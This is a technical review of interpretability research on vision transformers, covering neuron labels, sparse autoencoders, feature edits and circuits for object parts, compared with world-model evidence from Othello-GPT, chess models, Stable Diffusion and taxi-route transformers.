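Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled neurons in every layer of four ViTs: a supervised network, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. Each has 12 layers, and they examined 768 neurons per layer. They showed the networks about 113,000 images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. A separate CLIP model then scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted those images. If $B_k$ is the set of top images for neuron *k*, the score of a word *c* is

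$$\mathrm{sim}(c, k) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[p(c \mid B_k)\right] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

The first term is high if the word fits the neuron's top images, and the second term penalizes words that fit most images. The researchers kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left a little over 300 neurons per layer.

Colour labels dominate the first layer, where 19 neurons of the supervised network are labelled "green", and almost disappear by the last. Textures are most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the later ones. The number of different labels roughly doubles from the early layers to the late ones.

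The study sorts its labels into nine categories, including colours, textures, objects and natural things, but has no category for parts. A neuron labelled "wheel" would presumably count as an object and one labelled "wing" as a natural thing. The method is also poorly suited to finding parts because it scores whole images. If a neuron responds only to dogs' ears, its top images all show dogs, and "dog" may well fit them better than "ear". Some of the images came from the collection behind Network Dissection, which includes outlines of parts, but this method does not use outlines.

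The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs to name the bird species in CUB. They expected this task to require more attention to the parts of a bird. The share of neurons for colour rose, and the share for natural things rose slightly, but those categories would have hidden any new part detectors.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

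A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A single neuron then contributes to many features, and labelling it is of limited use. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to recover the directions. For a patch vector *x*, the version in Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, computes

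$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f(x)* is much longer than *x* (24,576 numbers instead of 768), and each entry is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

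so the features have to reproduce the vector while their total activation stays small, which pushes most entries to zero. Other versions simply keep the *k* largest activations and discard the rest.

To edit a feature, researchers change its activation and keep everything else the same. Suppose the vector at the dog's ear is (4.3, 1.6). An SAE approximates it as the sum of two features, "ear" with direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and "brown" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. The sum is (4.2, 1.6), leaving an error of (0.1, 0). Setting the "ear" activation to zero and adding the error back gives (1.3, 1.6), which represents something brown but not an ear.

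A transcoder has a similar form but a different target. It takes the input of the small network (MLP) that each layer applies to every token, and predicts that network's output. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trained theirs to minimize

$$\left\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b_{\text{dec}}\right) \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

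An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, so it is better suited to tracing how one feature produces another.

### What the features respond to

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the base-size DINOv2, allowing eight active features per token. The features reproduce more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Ordinary SAEs tend to find different features each time they are trained, so to make the results more stable, the researchers required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

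They then asked which features matter for three tasks that a linear layer can perform on top of DINOv2. If $d_k$ is the direction of feature *k*, $z_k$ its activation and $w_o$ the layer's weights for output *o*, then the importance of the feature is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(d_k \cdot w_o)$$

The most important features for classifying images include ones for objects and parts of objects, and a kind the researchers call "Elsewhere". For each of the classes rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features is of this kind. It is active almost everywhere except on the animal, but it vanishes when the animal is masked out. The feature therefore depends on the animal, although a map of where it is active would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

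The 50 most important features for labelling the object at each patch all follow borders. Some follow animal ears, and others follow the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. A feature that activates on ears across many images may therefore be responding to a thin outline against the sky rather than to the ear as a part. Depth estimation relies on features for perspective, shadows and changes in fine detail.

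Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to name features more directly in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained SAEs at every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. In a blind comparison, they and 16 non-experts rated the features as easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer. The clearest example of a separate unit for a part is a feature in layer 5 of the supervised ViT that responds to the foreheads of many different animals, even though the network never had part labels.

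It is still unknown how common part features are. Fel and colleagues group DINOv2's features by task and by the type of token they appear on. Kim and colleagues use categories such as line, colour, texture and object, and their definition of "object" lists both a dog and a dog's nose. Neither grouping gives a count of part features. A count would be fairly easy to get by measuring how well each feature's active patches overlap the part outlines in PartImageNet or Pascal-Part, as Network Dissection did for neurons.

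Such a check against labels would be better than relying on the usual quality scores for SAEs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe a feature from captions of the patches that activate it, and another predict the feature's activation on new patches from that description. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. They checked this score in a user study. Standard measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. An SAE that does well on the standard measures may therefore contain many features that people can't reliably name.

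### Changing one feature

Stevens and colleagues tested features by suppressing them. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's [CLS] token to name the bird species in CUB, which it did correctly 79.9% of the time. They then chose a region of a photograph, found the features most active there, and reduced one of them in layer 11 of 12. They give four examples:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
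|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Dark necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

The new predictions make sense, because each is a similar bird without the suppressed colour or marking. However, all four examples concern colours and markings, and none of the edits removes or changes a part. The necklace comes closest because it appears only on the chest, but suppressing it removes the marking and not the chest. According to the study, the method can also manipulate beak shape, but none of the examples shows this.

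Four examples can't show how often the method works. The researchers found them by hand with an interactive tool, and they report no success rate and no control in which they suppress an unrelated feature by the same amount. The control matters because a classifier's second choice for a blue jay is likely to be a similar bird anyway, so an arbitrary disturbance might sometimes produce an equally sensible answer.

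The second set of edits used DINOv2 and a linear layer that labels the object at each patch. Suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene changed the labels on the sand to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels stayed much the same. Suppressing a "bed" feature changed the labels on the pillows to "pillow" and those on the bedspread to "table". The edits are impressively local, but only one layer of DINOv2 lies between the edit and the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the network itself uses the feature.

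*From Activation to Intervention*, by Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), turns the edited activations back into a picture. The researchers multiply a feature's activation by a factor γ in the patches where it is strongest. For patch *p*,

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature *k* and $w_k$ its direction. With γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. A decoder that can reconstruct images from patch vectors then produces the edited image. This separates features that look the same on a map. Two features may both be active on a bird's speckled breast, but editing one changes whether there are speckles and editing the other changes how dense they are.

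One experiment tested whether the pictures help by giving a multimodal model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asking it which of two new images activates the feature more. The two images were similar overall, and guessing would be right half the time. NABirds is another collection of bird photographs. These are the accuracies for DINOv3's features.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
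|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation, plus edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The edited images raise accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lower it on ImageNet. Ordinary images in which the feature is inactive help much more. Even with all the evidence, the model is wrong about a quarter of the time, so the meaning of a typical feature is only partly clear. The decoder adds further uncertainty because it learned to make plausible pictures and may add changes that usually accompany the edited feature.

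### Circuits that include parts

Researchers who study circuits look for the chain of features or components that produces a particular output. Kim and colleagues estimate how much a feature *u* in one layer contributes to the output *m* through a feature *d* in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u - u')$$

Here *u'* is the median activation of *u* over the dataset. The formula multiplies three quantities: the amount by which *u* exceeds *u'*, the effect of *u* on *d*, and the effect of *d* on the output. The result is an approximation, but it avoids running the network again for each pair of features.

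In the supervised ViT, the researchers traced the class "freight car" in a single photograph. A freight-car feature in layer 10 draws on three features in layer 9, for graffiti, a container and a wheel. This looks much like the car detector in InceptionV1, except that the circuit contains no information about where the wheel is. To keep the circuit small, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches, so it would look the same wherever the wheels were.

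The researchers then switched off the graffiti feature because graffiti is often painted on freight cars but isn't part of one. They repeated this kind of edit for seven ImageNet classes with a similar problem. The score for telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The higher score is good evidence that the network uses the misleading features. The researchers report no such edit for the wheel, so the evidence for its role comes from the approximate formula.

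Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace connections between attention heads and MLPs instead of features. They take a photograph *x* and a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which a program has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. If $r_u$ is what component *u* passes on, the input to component *v* becomes

$$\sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

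where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for the connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The method removes connections one at a time and keeps those without which the network no longer recognizes the object. The resulting circuits have up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods. Żukowska and colleagues also weakened the circuit behind typographic attacks, in which writing added to a picture misleads CLIP, and this made the model more robust.

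The researchers' circuits are for whole classes, and the connections between heads aren't labeled by whether they carry information about a wheel. The researchers suggest adapting the method to other concepts, and it could be adapted to parts too. If the altered copy lacked only the wheels, the search would target the connections that carry information about wheels.

The transcoder study by Ding and colleagues examines a different relation, between concrete things and abstract ideas. It uses nearly 270,000 icons that represent 1,355 abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry". In CLIP and DINO, features for colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers, and features for objects such as fire or a face come before the abstract concept. Intervening on the intermediate features confirmed that they contribute to the final answer. The study classes a face as an object, although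 a face is part of a person. It also averages activations over all patches.

The labels in these circuits are also somewhat simpler than the features they describe. A language model lists what is visible in each icon, and a feature can only receive labels from that list. If a feature responds to both red things and circles, it is labeled "red" in any icon without a circle.

### Replacing one part with another

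None of these experiments edits the representation of one part and gets the output that a different part would produce. Most weaken or remove features that represent colours, markings, whole objects or graffiti. Gu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Carlyn and colleagues that may come closer, since it uses sparse features to make localized changes to images. Lepori and colleagues did replace one property with another by copying colours between objects inside CLIP, but these were properties of whole objects.

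Removing a feature is weaker evidence than replacing it, because almost any damage can stop a network from recognizing a blue jay. Far fewer edits would make it respond as it would to the same bird with a different bill. Image recognition has no rules like Othello's to determine the expected output after an edit, so the simplest way to find that output is to run the network on a second photograph in which the part really is different.

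Take two species that differ mainly in their bills, one short and one hooked. The researchers would first need a feature for each kind of bill, found with labelled parts and checked on birds of other colours and in other poses. They would then paste a hooked bill onto the short-billed bird, run the network on both pictures, and note how the output changes. Finally, they would go back to the original picture and exchange the features at the patches of the bill:

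$$h'_p = h_p - z_{\text{short}}\, w_{\text{short}} + z_{\text{hooked}}\, w_{\text{hooked}}$$

Let *m* be the network's score for the hooked-billed species minus its score for the short-billed one. The success of the edit is the share of the real change that it reproduces:

$$\frac{m(\text{edited}) - m(\text{original})}{m(\text{pasted}) - m(\text{original})}$$

If *m* is −4 for the original picture, 2 for the pasted picture and 0.5 after the edit, the edit reproduces 4.5 points of the 6-point increase, or 75%. A random edit of the same size should reproduce much less of it, and so should the same edit at the bird's feet. Without controls like these, the result would be as hard to interpret as the shuffling of DINOv2's same-object signal.

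The edit should also take place in the middle of the network, so that several more layers have to use the new bill before the classifier produces its output. If the classifier received the edited vectors directly, a change in its output would show only that it can detect the feature.

Leakage between parts makes the experiment harder, because the patches on the head and breast may hold information about the original bill that would remain after editing only the bill's patches. When Tomczyk and colleagues swapped parts under full attention, the new part rarely favoured its own species. In a network like that, even a real hooked bill barely changes the output, so an edit would have almost no effect to reproduce. The experiment needs a network whose output changes when the part in the picture changes.

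## Comparison with world models in language models

Researchers have run the replacement experiment thousands of times for the board game Othello, but not for object parts. Othello is therefore a useful standard for judging how far part features resemble a world model.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

Othello uses an 8-by-8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the player then flips the trapped discs. Because discs can change colour, you have to follow the whole game to know the colour of any one disc.

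Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input lists only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C5. It omits colours and flipped discs, and nothing in it indicates that the squares form a grid. The trained network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open on C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

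They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes had an error of only 1.7% at the seventh layer, but a probe that expressive might compute some of the board state itself.

The edits answer most of that worry. The researchers picked a position and a disc to change, then adjusted the activations *x* until the probe reported the new board *B'*:

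$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *p* is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from *B'*, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit over five successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit undid the change to the disc, presumably because it used activations that still encoded the old board.

The score compares the *N* legal moves on the new board with the network's top *N* predictions, counting both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, they cut it from 2.59 to 0.06. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves, especially for boards that never occur in training.

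### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because of the labels used. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so its activations represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

Suppose one number is +1 when the disc on D3 belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so over a whole game the number alone doesn't indicate the disc's colour. A linear probe can read "mine" from it perfectly but can't use it to read "black". A two-layer probe can combine it with whose turn it is to recover the colour, which is probably what the first study's probes did.

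In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, linear probes for black and white were about 75% accurate at every layer. For "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three.

With a linear code, an edit needs only one vector addition per layer. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 for no edit and 0.12 for the older method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. As a control, they list an accuracy of about 35% for probes on an untrained network, but this may be an error rate, since always guessing each square's most likely state gives 62% accuracy.

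The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned similar features of the board.

For object parts, too, a low probe score can result from the categories researchers chose. People label snouts and faces, but a network may divide animals differently. One of PDiscoFormer's parts, for example, covered a dog's snout but a bear's whole face.

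### Which layers use the board

Hazineh and colleagues also tested where in the network the representation of the board affects its predictions. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on the second move, and edited a single layer so that the linear probe decoded the board as it would be after the first move. They then checked how closely the predictions resembled those for the first move. On average over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

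The edits to the last two layers probably failed because the network has already computed its moves by that point, so the board state still present in the activations no longer affects the output.

Something similar may explain why the one-layer network didn't use the board it encoded. After its only layer, the network has just one linear step left to produce its predictions, and a linear step can't compute the combinations of discs that determine whether a move is legal, so the network must find its moves in some other way. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer did use its board, so even a small network can do this.

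Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network seems to have shortcuts for crowded positions. Edits to every layer still worked in that half, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Othello-GPT apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts. That may be why Hazineh and colleagues, who edited one layer at a time, saw weaker effects late in the game.

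The part clusters come from DINO's last layer, which raises the same doubt about whether the network uses their part information.

### Chess

Toshniwal and colleagues could test for legal destinations because their chess notation gives a move's starting square before its destination. The move f1b5 takes a piece from f1 to b5, so predicting a legal destination after "f1" requires information about which piece stands there and what blocks its way.

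They trained a 12-layer network on 200,000 games. For the piece the player actually moved next, 97.7% of the network's predicted destinations were legal, compared with 91.9% for other pieces that could have moved. With only 15,000 training games, the figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%, so this ability requires a lot of data.

To test whether the network tracked where pieces were, the researchers ended a sequence of moves with a letter such as "N" and checked whether the network named the square of a knight that could move. It was right at least 99.6% of the time for each type of piece. This is close to perfect tracking, but the letters also appeared in 15% of the training moves, which is a mild form of supervision.

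The newest benchmark, *Chess-World-Model* (May 2026), has ten million games and trains networks to output the full state of the game after every move. This is a good way to compare how well different architectures update a state, but it can't show whether a board representation emerges without supervision, because the networks are trained to output the board.

### The cases side by side

One study of images does include edits with a predictable result. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for a representation of depth inside Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose features distinguish left from right well. The table compares their study with the work on the two games and on object parts.

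| | Othello | Chess | Object parts | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the input shows | Squares played, in order | Start and end square of each move | The visible parts themselves | A text prompt and noise that slowly becomes a picture |
| Ground truth | Computed from the rules | Computed from the rules | Labels made by people | Estimates by other networks |
| Does the state change by rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
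| How researchers decoded it | Two-layer and linear probes | Prompts | Clusters, matching, linear probes | Linear probes |
| Do edits change the output as predicted? | Yes, except in late layers | Not tested by Toshniwal and colleagues | Not tested by replacing a part | Largely |

Most of Othello's advantages as a test case come from its rules, which have no equivalent in photographs. A feature for "ear" may be just as real as one for "my disc on D3", but showing this is much harder.

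### What a photograph already shows

The more serious difference, in the first row, is that a photograph shows the dog's ears but a list of moves doesn't show the board. A network that turns ear pixels into ear features may only have reformatted its input, and that wouldn't be enough to give it a world model, since a camera also stores images of ears without having one.

The contrast is a matter of degree, however. In Othello too, the input completely determines the answer, and a short program can compute it. Part of the board can even be read directly from the list of moves, since the occupied squares are the four central starting squares and the squares on the list. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first attention step. Only the colours of the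 discs require substantial computation. The important questions are how much computation is needed to get from the input to the fact, and whether the network does it.

By that measure, grouping across species is a reasonable reply. A simple comparison of pixels would not group a dog's ear with a cat's, let alone with a cartoon's. But it is unclear how much the ViT's training contributes to this grouping. In Othello, probes on an untrained network show how much training added. The studies of labelled part probes lack that baseline, and a convolutional network's features separated bird parts only somewhat less well than DINO's. Even with a good baseline, the ear detector would still be detecting something visible in the image.

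Hidden parts would make a better case. If a fence post covers a dog's left ear, the dog still has the ear, but the picture doesn't show it. A network that represents the animal and not just the picture should hold some information about where that ear is. There are a few hints that networks do this. On synthetic boards, a network trained with masking restored objects that were entirely hidden, provided that training hid large enough areas. DINOv2 also seems to link regions of one deer that don't touch in the picture. But its features will match a car's hidden wheel to a visible one on the other side.

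A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could paste posts over ears whose positions they know and train a probe to locate the covered ear from the patch vectors. For comparison, they could train a second predictor on only the positions of the visible eyes and muzzle. If the probe were off by 12 pixels on average and the second predictor by 20, the vectors would contain information about the hidden ear beyond what ordinary proportions predict. Researchers should also run the test on an untrained network, because the probe can learn some anatomy itself.

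The picture also shows some structure only indirectly, such as which person a hand belongs to. The reply is fairly strong in this case because DINOv2's attention separates the body parts of different people, but it is weaker for the difference between an animal's own left and right.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a transformer that receives the current position and treats every square as a token, much as a ViT treats patches of a photograph. Because the input already shows where the pieces are, finding them in the network's activations would prove little. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked instead for the best moves later in the game, which the position doesn't show. They found that the network represents these moves and that its output depends on them in some positions. Vision researchers could likewise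 look for facts that a photograph doesn't show.

### Depth inside an image generator

Depth is at least partly one such fact, because a flat picture contains clues to distance but doesn't record it. The version of Stable Diffusion that Chen and colleagues studied learned from pictures and captions, without any depth data.

The generator starts from noise and removes some of it at each of 15 steps. At every step the researchers trained linear probes on the self-attention layers. One probe predicted depth and another predicted which pixels belong to the main object. They scored the second with the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted region *A* with the reference region *B*:

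$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

At the last step the Dice score was 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a generator with random weights. The error in relative depth was 0.47, compared with 0.95.

The generator represents the layout well before it is easy to read from the picture, which bears on the re-encoding objection. By the fifth step the object score had reached 0.84, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. Standard networks for finding objects and estimating depth failed on these early pictures, but that alone is weak evidence because they had been trained on clean photographs. The researchers also trained a probe on the separate network that converts the generator's compressed pictures into pixels. This is a fairer comparison because the probe was trained on the same noisy material, and it scored only 0.15 at the fifth step and 0.71 at the last.

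The researchers then tested whether the generator uses this layout. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, changed the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and let the generator finish. In about 1,850 edits, the median Dice score between the new object and the shifted outline was 0.69. The unedited pictures scored 0.46, since the old and new outlines often overlap. Similar edits to the depth map lowered the error from 1.02 to 0.63. Edits late in the process couldn't move the object, much as edits to Othello-GPT's last layers couldn't change its moves.

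These edits succeed less completely than the ones in Othello. The labels are also less reliable, because other networks produced the outlines and depths, both the original ones and those used to score the results. But the edits have a specific target, such as moving a motorbike to a chosen spot, which general damage to the network wouldn't achieve. Their effects are also easier to test than in DINO, because the generator's output is a picture that anyone can inspect.

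The Stable Diffusion study is the closest vision result to the Othello one, although it doesn't concern parts and Stable Diffusion isn't a plain ViT. Its method could extend to parts. For example, one could try to edit the activations to change the represented position of an animal's ears, then check whether the ears move in the generated image.

### Maps that don't fit together

The evidence from language models has problems too. Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a network can make legal predictions without representing the state. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

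Their stricter standard looks at whole continuations. Let $L^W(q)$ be all the sequences that the rules allow from state *q*, and $L^m(s)$ all those to which the model gives a non-negligible probability after the sequence *s*. The model has recovered the world if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it. This gives two tests. If a taxi can reach the same corner by driving north and then east or east and then north, the model should allow the same onward routes after both. And if two sequences lead to different places, the model should allow some routes from one that it rejects from the other.

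The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current corner | Same place, same onward routes | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
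| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second and third columns are the usual evidence for a world model, and every network scores well on them. The other two columns show that the routes don't fit a single map. The map that the researchers tried to draw from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. Small changes also disrupted the network trained on shortest routes. Replacing just 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. For the random-walk network, 74% of routes were still valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

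Some of the poor scores reflect the training data more than a bad map. A network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give legal detours almost no probability, and the test counts any turn with a probability below 1% as forbidden.

The same caution applies to Othello. The network trained on random games passed both tests, and its games stayed nearly perfect when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, failed. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so predicting their games depends less on knowing the full rules. Vafa and colleagues say the two networks perform similarly on the older measures, but they overstate the similarity. In the original study, the championship network made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time and its best probe misread 9.4% of squares. Both rates were clearly higher than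 the other network's.

A probe can identify the correct intersection 91% of the time in a model whose implied street map is incoherent. Similarly, a probe that labels ears and paws correctly doesn't show that the network represents a coherent animal.

### Transfer to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the test is how a network generalizes after a little further training. The researchers give each state an arbitrary label, such as 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled examples, and look at its predictions for new inputs. If $\hat{m}_D$ is the network after training on the small dataset *D*, and φ gives the true state of an input, the first score is

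$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j)\} \;\middle|\; \varphi(x_i) = \varphi(x_j)\right]$$

The first score is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction. A second score measures how often inputs in different states get different predictions, because a network that always answers 0 would get a perfect first score.

In Othello, the networks generalized more by the set of legal next moves than by the board. They tended to give the same label to two boards with different discs but the same legal moves. This is consistent with the probe results, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on the legal moves, which its original task rewarded, when it learns something new. The test is also harsh in that its second score penalizes similar labels for boards that differ by one disc, which a network that represents the board square by square might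 reasonably give.

The same study trained a transformer on simulated orbits. The model predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor and implied different, nonsensical laws of gravity for different samples of the data.

A version for object parts would be easy to run. Researchers could label ears 1 and muzzles 0 in a few photographs of dogs, train a small layer on DINO's patch vectors, and see which label it gives a cat's ears. DINO might do well, since its vectors already group ears across species. The original supervised ViT might do worse, because its last layer groups patches by species first.

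### A collection of local rules

The computation that produces Othello-GPT's board may not resemble the rules of the game. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes work from 2024 in which student researchers traced individual neurons. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies to one spot on the board and is sometimes wrong. The students conjecture that many such rules, added together, nearly always produce the right board.

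Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello study because its probes were so powerful. The linear result changed that, and Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to refute it. But Mitchell thinks a world model needs more than a readable state that affects the output. It should also be abstract and easy to use, like a mechanical model of the solar system. Othello-GPT's rules seem closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted well using many separate corrections, and the rules wouldn't carry over to a 10-by-10 board. Mitchell concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

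The local rules give good reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has learned the game as a person would, but less reason to doubt that it represents the board. The edits work even on boards that no sequence of moves could produce, so the later layers respond to the encoded board itself. Othello-GPT also had to depart from step-by-step play to some extent, because a game can last 60 moves and a network with eight layers can't update the board once per move.

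The same criticism is much weaker for object parts. Othello has exact rules that a network could have learned but apparently didn't, whereas ears have no exact definition. Recognizing an ear may only ever involve a collection of cues, such as a pointed outline, fur and a place on top of a head. These cues could fail on unusual animals, and researchers can test for that with ordinary photographs.

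### Definitions that require prediction

These disputes are partly about how to define "world model". By Hazineh and colleagues' broad definition, Othello-GPT clearly has one, and a network has at least a modest one if parts such as ears can be decoded from its activations. Othello-GPT also meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's causal condition, but experiments on object parts have not yet established whether vision transformers do.

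Vafa and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2024, which requires the model to get every possible continuation right. It assumes a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. A photograph of a dog isn't a sequence of moves, so the standard would have to be adapted. One adaptation would use pairs of photographs. Two photographs of the same dog in the same pose under different light should get the same part labels, and two that differ only in one ear should get different labels at that ear.

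World models in reinforcement learning usually predict the effects of actions, and Othello-GPT has some of what it would need to do this. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting that signal for one disc cut the errors, measured against the correspondingly changed board, from 1.69 to 0.49. These results concern the last move and don't show that the model can work out what a future move would do.

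*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives weaker evidence that a model represents the future of a game. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features in the second to fourth layers that track whether a disc is safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. The features varied between training runs, and they might only respond to corners and edges, where discs are usually safe. The look-ahead in Leela is better evidence of something like simulation, but Leela is built to play well, so representing future moves is much more useful to it.

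A ViT trained on single photographs has little opportunity to learn how scenes change. Failing a definition of "world model" based on prediction would therefore be little evidence about whether the network represents the dog's parts. But it would be a good reason to call the finding a representation of a scene and keep "world model" for networks that can also predict how the scene changes.
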